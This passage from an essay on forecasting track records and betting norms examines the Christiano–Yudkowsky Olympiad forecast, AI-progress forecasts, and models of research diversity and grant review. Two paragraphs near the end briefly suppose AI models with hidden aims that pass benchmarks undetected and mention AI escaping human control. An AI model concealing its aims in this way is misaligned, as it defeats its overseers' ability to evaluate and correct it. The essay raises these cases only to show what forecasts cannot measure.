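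Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the rule of predicting no change, which is close to the futurist's rock, or the rule of extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

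The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about the long-term risks. Every correlation was close to zero, so neither sceptics of AI risk nor people worried about it can cite this tournament as evidence that better forecasters agree with them. But the result is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 38 questions, many of them related, and groups that differed so little in accuracy, chance could easily hide a modest relationship.

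A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that several forecasters whom Alexander had singled out for strong results in his contests, including the Samotsvety group and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader saw this as a hint that forecasting accuracy and estimates of AI risk are related, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities.

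A more basic problem is that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the tournament's short-term questions may not show who is right. Two people who give the same forecasts get the same score, however much they disagree about 2100.

Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest this could be because people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. This may be true of some participants, but someone who sincerely believes that AI will look fairly ordinary until it becomes very powerful would make the same forecasts.

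### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both take the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously, but in 2021 they disagreed about how it would arrive. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over several years, with plenty of visible growth along the way. Yudkowsky expected modest economic effects until some AI crossed a threshold and rapidly became too powerful to control. They looked for a way to test their disagreement in a discussion that September, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published as a transcript.

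Yudkowsky and Christiano first discussed past progress in Go. Yudkowsky saw the rapid improvement of the Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero as evidence for sudden jumps. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then redid the calculation and decided that it was probably about ten. Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. They didn't agree on what the case showed.

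They disagreed even less about the near future. Christiano said that both of them expected AI to look "kind of like other stuff in the near future" and differed about where that would lead. Yudkowsky answered that he worried about advanced AI because he expected it to be different from coal, nuclear weapons or biology. Christiano replied that this didn't seem to give Yudkowsky any short-term predictions.

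In November, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic he chose in AI, science or technology. He was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept describing events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 as surprises for people with Christiano's views. If those views kept failing, he argued, Yudkowsky should be able to say where they would fail next. He suggested collecting small disagreements. For example, if Yudkowsky gave each of five unrelated events a 20% chance, Christiano gave each 5%, and none of them happened, that outcome would have been about 2.4 times as likely under Christiano's forecasts as under Yudkowsky's.

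Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano both knew enough about forecasting to extend trends while there were trends to extend. His own scenario was business as usual until the world began to end. He also found it very hard to think of events that he considered 75% likely and Christiano 25% likely.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about economic growth, but that disagreement was nearly impossible to bet on. Christiano gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky thought the world would probably end first. He could win before 2045 only if the world was too close to ending for four such years to happen, which would leave him little time to use the money.

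Christiano was right that someone who makes the same predictions as everyone else can't later claim them as a success, but they aren't a failure either. If Yudkowsky's and Christiano's theories give the same probability to everything that happens before 2030, nothing that happens by then should change anyone's mind about which is correct. A norm that people should bet on their claims or withdraw them would penalise Yudkowsky for the timing of his predictions, whether or not they were sound.

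### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a question they disagreed on in mathematics. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if AI made shocking progress at proving theorems in 2023 and then won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at around 1%, later 2%, and the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

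The Metaculus forecast for AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 was about 8%, and Yudkowsky put the chance at at least 16%. Christiano then doubled his estimate to 8% after looking at past Olympiads and finding that contestants could sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He still gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving a contest's hardest problem under the same conditions.

In early 2022 Christiano set out how much credit each of them should get. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so he would gain one bit. If it didn't, Christiano would have given the result a probability of 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, and would gain about an eighth of a bit:

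- AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- AI doesn't win gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Suppose an onlooker gave Yudkowsky and Christiano equal weight beforehand. After a gold, the onlooker would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, whereas without one, Christiano would get about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. About eight failures to win gold would cancel one success.

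In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. This earned Yudkowsky his bit under Christiano's formula, even though the original challenge had required developers to release their AI openly. Yudkowsky had excluded that condition from his forecast, and Christiano had said he didn't care about it.

A commenter had objected that onlookers would be overreacting badly if they doubled the weight they gave Yudkowsky's views, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested an increase of about 5%. Christiano agreed, before the result was known, that his formula was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote.

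The difference matters if people apply the weights to other questions. Suppose one adviser thinks an AI catastrophe is 90% likely and another thinks it is 10% likely. With equal weights, their average is 50%. Doubling the first adviser's weight because of a mathematics Olympiad medal raises the average to 63%, while a 5% increase in weight raises it only to 51%. The medal seems too weak a reason to raise the estimate by 13 percentage points.

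The size of the credit also depended on how long Christiano had spent reading old Olympiad problems. If he had not raised his forecast from 4% before the deadline, the same result would have earned Yudkowsky two bits instead of one. That revision had nothing to do with Christiano's theory of how AI would transform the economy.

Luck played a part too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, to argue that the 2025 contest was unusually lopsided. Normally two of the six problems are hard, but that year only one was, and it was among the three hardest since 2000. The AI systems solved the five easier problems, which were no harder than problems AI had already solved, and failed on the hard one. Christiano had warned that AI would get four attempts before the end of 2025 and that one of those years might happen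 to suit it.

### Which of them held the unlikely view?

Whether this story counts as a contrarian's victory over a more conventional forecaster depends on the comparison. Yudkowsky's 16% was twice the Metaculus figure, but one commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would be on his side, though he wasn't sure. He said he would have liked Yudkowsky to have the more contrarian view.

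Traders in a play-money market on Manifold gave gold a higher probability than either of them, at least for a while. It stood at 58% before one user pushed it down to 40%. Later in 2022, the tournament's experts gave gold 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano, and its superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Compared with those superforecasters, Christiano also held an unusual view that turned out well.

Yudkowsky himself thought AI probably wouldn't win a gold medal, so he would have turned down an even-odds bet that it would. If AI had failed, someone counting only hits and misses might still have counted the forecast as one of his errors. But if a bet paying a dollar for a gold medal had been priced at 12 cents, he and Christiano would each have expected to gain 4 cents by taking opposite sides. The exchange worked because they wrote down probabilities and agreed in advance how to compare them, which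 protects an unlikely view better than demanding that someone bet or back down.

Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast is still a poor test of his near-certainty about doom, because it came mainly from a hunch that theorem-proving would advance quickly if people put more effort into it. After the 2025 result, one reader of the exchange admitted losing track of what had caused the disagreement.

### Almost everyone underestimated AI

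The hunch about theorem-proving looks better now than it did after the Olympiad. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

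Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who had predicted it. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy". But Todd chose this example after the prediction came true, and nobody compiles a list of the bold predictions about AI that Marcus was right to dismiss.

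Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done quite well. This is a problem for a norm that rewards good records in other fields, since superforecasters earned theirs largely on geopolitics.

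He included his own forecasts in the review. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for a competitive programming test was also much too low. He did better on the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. His forecast of six hours looked about right.

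Todd chose which forecasts to include, and a different selection could make forecasters look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the median answers to a survey about benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were also fairly close on a test of software engineering and almost exactly right on a test of AI research skills. They underestimated scores on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points and on a test of simple computer use by about 13. The two reviews suggest that when forecasters were wrong, they usually expected slower progress than occurred, and that their errors were larger when they looked further ahead or predicted progress in original mathematics.

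Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Todd and most others had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there weren't any. But superforecasters underestimated revenue at AI companies. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies were already at $100 billion by July.

Unlike Yudkowsky's theory, *AI 2027* made many distinctive near-term predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start, but they considered that a worse measure. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence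 would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

The scenario predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, but Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. Its authors deserve credit for that, especially since many readers had considered such rapid progress far-fetched. A dissenter can build a useful record on the speed of AI progress within a year or two, but it is much harder to build one on what goals very capable AI will have or whether people will be able to control it.

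### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of danger

Someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will be dangerous. Yudkowsky and a technology executive who thinks AI will be safe might both have expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A researcher might also expect slow progress but think that very capable AI will probably escape human control once it arrives. The surprises of the past few years favour people who expected rapid progress, whatever they think about alignment.

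Faster progress gives sceptics some reason to raise their estimates, because AI can cause a catastrophe this century only if someone builds a sufficiently capable system. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked superforecasters to assume that AI matching or transforming human work would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, to about 1%. That was still only a third of the AI experts' estimate, which assumed nothing about when such AI would arrive. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after very capable AI existed, which benchmark results do not settle.

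The same is true of the dissenter who thinks a training method, if widely adopted, has a 40% chance of producing models with hidden aims, while her colleagues think the chance is 4%. A model with hidden aims could do just as well on mathematics and programming tests as one without them, so she and her colleagues could give identical forecasts for every benchmark in the tournament. Whether they all scored well or all missed the Olympiad result, their scores would not show who was right about the training method.

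If she had predicted the recent progress on benchmarks when most of her colleagues hadn't, people would have some reason to think she understood these systems well. They could reasonably read her argument more carefully, much as Alexander recommends for anyone with one good original idea. It would be much less reasonable for them to raise their own estimate from 4% to 40% because she had been right about FrontierMath. Similarly, a poor forecast of AI companies' revenue would hardly count against her.

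The tournament's resolved questions covered weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI's abilities, and the next large group resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. Other questions the Forecasting Research Institute highlights for 2030 cover research spending, employment and the software industry's share of the American economy. These should show who better understood the speed and economic effects of AI, but an AI that concealed its aims could contribute to all of those figures just as easily as one that didn't.

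## Whether the pressure changes what researchers work on

A betting norm does limited harm if people keep quiet on a forum but carry on with their research. It would do much more harm if it made them drop valuable work. Suppose a researcher can choose between a risky project, with a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 units, and a safe project, with a 60% chance of producing something worth 5. Over a career of ten projects, she could expect an average of 0.5 successes and 50 units of value from risky projects, or six successes and 30 units from safe ones. Anyone who judges researchers by counting their successes will therefore prefer that she choose safe projects.

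Defenders of betting norms can answer that the 5% chance of success is only her own estimate. If the true chance is 0.05%, the risky project is worth 0.05 units, and she could waste her career on projects like it. The risky project is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 3%, so someone has to work out whether it is.

Her track record is little help with that. Ten risky projects would all fail about 60% of the time if each had a 5% chance of success, and 99.5% of the time if each had a 0.05% chance. Ten failures therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.7, and it would take 59 failures in a row to favour it by 20 to 1. A funder would do better to examine her reasoning, or to ask for early tests like those Christiano hopes will let ARC find out within a year if its plan is failing.

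### Why a community needs people on unpopular approaches

Researchers shouldn't necessarily all work on the approach they agree is most promising. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all use crystallography because they agree it is more likely to work, and "they are still working on the problem".

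Kitcher assumed that the chemists know each method's chances, that they can recognise a correct answer, and that the two methods never both succeed. In one version of his model, each extra worker adds less than the one before. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is

*p*(1 − exp(−*kn*))

where *p* is the highest chance the method could reach with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.5, and *p* is 60% for crystallography and 10% for model-building. If everyone uses crystallography, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 14 people build models instead, the chance rises to almost 70%, because the other 86 are more than enough to get everything crystallography can offer.

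Kitcher then imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone who used it has the same chance of getting the prize, so a method with few users becomes more attractive. With the numbers above, the chemists stop switching once 14 of them are building models, at which point either method gives each of them about a 0.7% chance of the prize. Selfish chemists can therefore serve their community better than high-minded ones who all choose the method more likely to work.

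The prize works like long odds because it pays more to someone who is right when few others are. If the chemists' employers merely recorded who had picked the method that worked, everyone would go back to crystallography. The kind of betting norm a community has therefore matters, because even-odds bets and tallies of wins reward people for joining the majority, while bets at suitable odds can reward less popular choices.

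The dissenter's disagreement with her field is also useful in this model. Suppose the other chemists put model-building's potential at 1%. By their estimate, someone who switched alone would have about a 0.4% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so none of them will switch. Yet if they are right, the community would still gain nearly a percentage point by having six people build models. A dissenter who puts the potential at 10% would estimate her own chance of the prize at 3.9% and start building models. If her colleagues persuaded her that it was 1%, the community would lose its only model-builder.

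In principle, a researcher could accept her colleagues' estimate and build models anyway. Kitcher distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it, and thought someone might reasonably pursue an approach she considers inferior, given what everyone else is doing. He was glad that Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show it was impossible. A bet tests only what people believe, so du Toit could have bet against continental drift and carried on studying it, though his colleagues might have found this odd.

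In another version of the model, a method achieves little until enough people work on it. One person who leaves crystallography then gains nothing, so a large community can get stuck on one method. Kitcher's remedy was to have laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once. A funder could do something similar for an unlikely hypothesis about AI by paying for a team, which would help more than protecting one researcher from criticism.

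### When rewards fail to spread people out

Michael Strevens applied the same approach to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains this custom as a way of dividing researchers among programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

Kitcher and Strevens assumed that scientists know what all their colleagues are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped this assumption. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. The scientists earned rewards according to how much they added to a project's chance of success, and could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance on a map 35 units wide. When they could see no further than 12 units,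 most chose the easier project. When they could see less than 7 units, nobody chose the harder one. Rewarding researchers for what they add to a project may therefore fail to produce variety in a field where much of the work is private, as it is at AI companies.

Sharing results too widely can cause the opposite problem. In one kind of model, scientists choose between two methods with nearly the same success rate, say 50% and 49.9%. They always use whichever looks better so far, and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky ones can make the whole community abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Groups in which each scientist sees fewer results find the better method more often. Stubborn scientists also help, because they keep testing a method after a bad start. But a group that is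 both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree.

Ideally, people in these models pursue different approaches long enough to test them and then converge on one. *Better than Best*, which credits this idea of "transient diversity" to Zollman and others, reports that groups whose members adopt any better solution they find can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one available. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that maintain variety can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

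A public forecast could make researchers' choices of project more alike or more varied. If everyone on a forum sees a median forecast of 1% for an approach and chooses projects accordingly, they may all abandon it at once. But if the forecast comes with a market, someone who thinks the community has given up too early can profit from staying. The scientists in the models don't publish forecasts or bet, so the models don't show which effect is larger.

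Risk-taking could also die out without anyone changing their mind. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates laboratories that spread their way of working when they succeed. Larger rewards for risky successes make risk-taking more likely to spread, but laboratories that do risky work gain less credit if they struggle to win support or publish. Suppose a new laboratory closes unless at least one of its first three projects succeeds. It survives 94% of the time if each project has a 60% chance of success, but only 14% of the time if each has a 5% chance, even if the riskier projects are worth more on average.

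### What happens to risky work in science

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on how scientists judge unusual ideas. The researchers helped an American medical school run a grant competition for research on endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities. The most novel fifth of proposals received lower scores, but among the less novel ones, slightly more novelty raised scores.

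Boudreau and colleagues found no evidence that the evaluators were protecting their own interests. More likely, people misjudge ideas that lie outside what they know. But the experiment couldn't randomise novelty, and the estimate for novelty used only the 689 pairs of evaluators and proposals with enough information about the applicants. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average, in which case the low scores may be partly deserved.

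Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones did. A dissenter may therefore get her toughest reviews from the people who know her subject best. Some of that toughness is probably useful, because experts notice problems that others miss.

Being refused funding changes what scientists study. According to earlier research that Boudreau and colleagues cite, scientists give up between a third and a half of the projects they fail to get funded. But many of them probably had no other way to pay for the work, which is a different pressure from the embarrassment of losing a bet.

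In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined renewals of more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether a project had extreme outcomes, how disruptive it was, how far it departed from the investigator's earlier work, and how much it stood out from the rest of the field. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, after allowing for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. The gap was larger for new investigators.

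This doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong. Risky projects fail more often, and a failure can be a good reason to stop. In a 2023 Brookings essay, Azoulay suggested that the NIH use its own records to find out whether applicants also face a penalty the first time they apply for funding. In another 2023 Brookings essay, Stephan and Franzoni noted that researchers studying the NIH can't see unfunded proposals and have to rely on indirect measures of risk.

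Scientists seem to take more risks when their funders are more patient. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso had earlier compared NIH grantees with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds scientists for several years, gives them considerable freedom and tolerates some early failure. The Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH grantees, and their research moved in more novel directions. The comparison tried to account for differences between the two groups, but the institute did not choose its investigators at random, so some of the gap may come from who they were.

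Novel work can also look worse than it is if people judge it too soon. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan followed about 1.06 million papers published in 2001 for 14 years. They classed a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if those journals came from distant fields. Only 11% of papers met this test. The most novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. These papers were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain that advantage.

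Over the full period, a highly novel paper had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the top 1% most cited papers in its field. If a comparable ordinary paper had a 1% chance, a highly novel one would have about 1.4%, so success would still be very unlikely. The true advantage may be smaller, because the data leave out projects that failed before publication. Wang and colleagues nonetheless give funders a good reason not to judge an unusual idea after two or three years. Bets and forecasting questions about AI often resolve that soon, because bettors don't like to wait.

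Some scientists take risks despite this pressure. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that researchers pass up most opportunities for high-risk work but still take more risk than they would if they only wanted citations. Highly cited papers, and papers by the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, were more likely to use rare and risky strategies. This suggests that the hope of a large reward keeps some people working on risky projects, much as Kitcher's model predicts. It doesn't show that risky work usually succeeds, because scientists who took similar risks and failed don't win prizes.

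### How much grant review resembles a betting norm

A grant renewal resembles an informal track record. Reviewers see what a project achieved, which is usually little if it had a 5% chance of success. They don't normally have a probability that the applicant stated in advance, so they can't distinguish someone who said the chance was 5% from someone who promised a breakthrough. The NIH evidence is therefore most relevant to a community that remembers people's failed predictions but forgets the odds they gave, as Barnett feared his readers would.

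The pressure is much less relevant to people who bet at fair odds or use a proper scoring rule. A dissenter who thinks the odds are wrong can profit by betting against them, but she gains nothing if a grant panel underrates her. As Hanson complained in 1990, the panel's members also risk little if they judge badly. A panel decides whether she can afford to do the work at all, while most bets about AI are small enough that she could lose one and keep working.

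Grant panels and forecasting platforms both tend to combine opinions in ways that hide disagreement. *Choose Your Moments* points out that funding agencies typically average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. A proposal with scores of 9 and 3 loses to one with two scores of 7. If nine forecasters say 1% and one says 10%, the median is 1%. A funder who looked at the individual forecasts would see the disagreement and could ask the dissenter about it.

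### Long shots in alignment research

The people who fund and lead AI safety research often say they welcome long shots. Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting work with more than a 90% chance of failing, as long as the expected value was high enough. Christiano chose to lead ARC while giving its most ambitious goals a 10% chance of success, and AE Studio argues for a portfolio of neglected approaches because one of them might work. In a community where people reason like this, a researcher can admit that her idea will probably fail without giving a funder a reason to reject it. Stating a probability may even help her, since a funder needs one to calculate the expected value.

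But a funder that says it tolerates failure may still be reluctant to renew a grant after a project fails. The NIH has been considering how to encourage risk-taking, yet its reviewers have long renewed risky grants less often. Christiano is also unusually well known. A student with the same 10% estimate and no reputation might be received less favorably, especially if AI safety funders, like the NIH, are harder on newcomers.

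Nobody seems to have studied directly whether betting or forecasting pressure makes AI researchers change what they work on, and the testimony in these disputes is about other things. Barnett worried that a lost bet would destroy his credibility, but he made the bet and later explained in public why he was losing. Cowen and Sumner disliked being asked to bet but kept publishing their views. Ngo thought that audits of people's records favour quieter thinkers over innovative ones, but he didn't name anyone who had abandoned a project because of such audits.

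The lack of testimony is weak evidence that betting pressure rarely drives people out of promising research. People who drop an idea to avoid embarrassment are unlikely to announce it, and a student who never starts a project may not remember considering it. But rationalists and effective altruists write a great deal about the faults of their own communities, often under pseudonyms. If this happened regularly, a few of the people affected would probably have said so by now.

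A funder could find out more at little cost by randomly asking half of its applicants to publish a forecast of their project's success and telling the other half that it won't score any forecasts. Judges who don't know which group each proposal came from could then rate how unusual the proposals are. Azoulay's essay for Brookings proposes randomised experiments on NIH peer review for similar reasons. An anonymous survey would be easier still, and could ask researchers which ideas they had dropped in the past two years and why, without mentioning bets until the end. It would be most important to survey researchers who had left the field, though they would also be the hardest to find.

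### Other reasons to conform

Medical researchers face a penalty for risky work even though they have practically no betting norm. So if most alignment researchers work on the same few approaches, that is weak evidence against betting, since ordinary competition for grants could produce the same result. AE Studio blames the concentration of talent and money and doesn't mention bets.

Hanson gives a less innocent explanation in *Beware Change-Blocking Priors*. He imagines an alliance of research groups whose funding depends on certain beliefs. The more money a new claim threatens, the more evidence the alliance will want for it, however likely the claim is. Such alliances can also exclude and disparage people who explore the alternatives. Hanson thinks this is a serious mistake because claims that would matter greatly if true and are only modestly unlikely are "especially promising as targets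 of study", and the dissenter's 10% hypothesis fits that description well.

A reader of *Beware Change-Blocking Priors* replied that a high standard of proof makes sense when someone stands to gain a lot from a claim, because the evidence is then more likely to be selective or fake. Hanson had partly conceded this in the post. The argument also applies to AI risk, since a researcher who persuades funders of a new danger may well receive the money to study it.

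Hanson thinks prediction markets can be part of the remedy, but only if they are legal, people generally believe the prices, and anyone who says a price is wrong is expected to bet against it. Another reader asked how such markets could apply to important questions that the reader believed academics lie about. The reader thought a contrarian on one such question had no market to make money in at the time. Contrarians about AI risk are not much better off, since the few markets on the subject are small.

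The stakes are usually small, so betting pressure is most likely to affect research indirectly, through employers and funders who treat a researcher's bets and forecasts as a sign of ability. If they remember that she was wrong but forget the odds she gave, she has the same reason to choose safe topics as a scientist whose grant is up for renewal.

AI could make this problem worse. An old result from economics is that people who are paid for what others can measure put less effort into what others can't. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies this result to automated research. Automation lets researchers adapt to such rewards faster, and according to the paper, this could affect which questions a community continues to support. A forecasting record is easy to measure, so if funders began to rely on one, researchers could use AI agents to forecast hundreds of short-term questions.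 A good score would then be even weaker evidence that their long shots deserve support.
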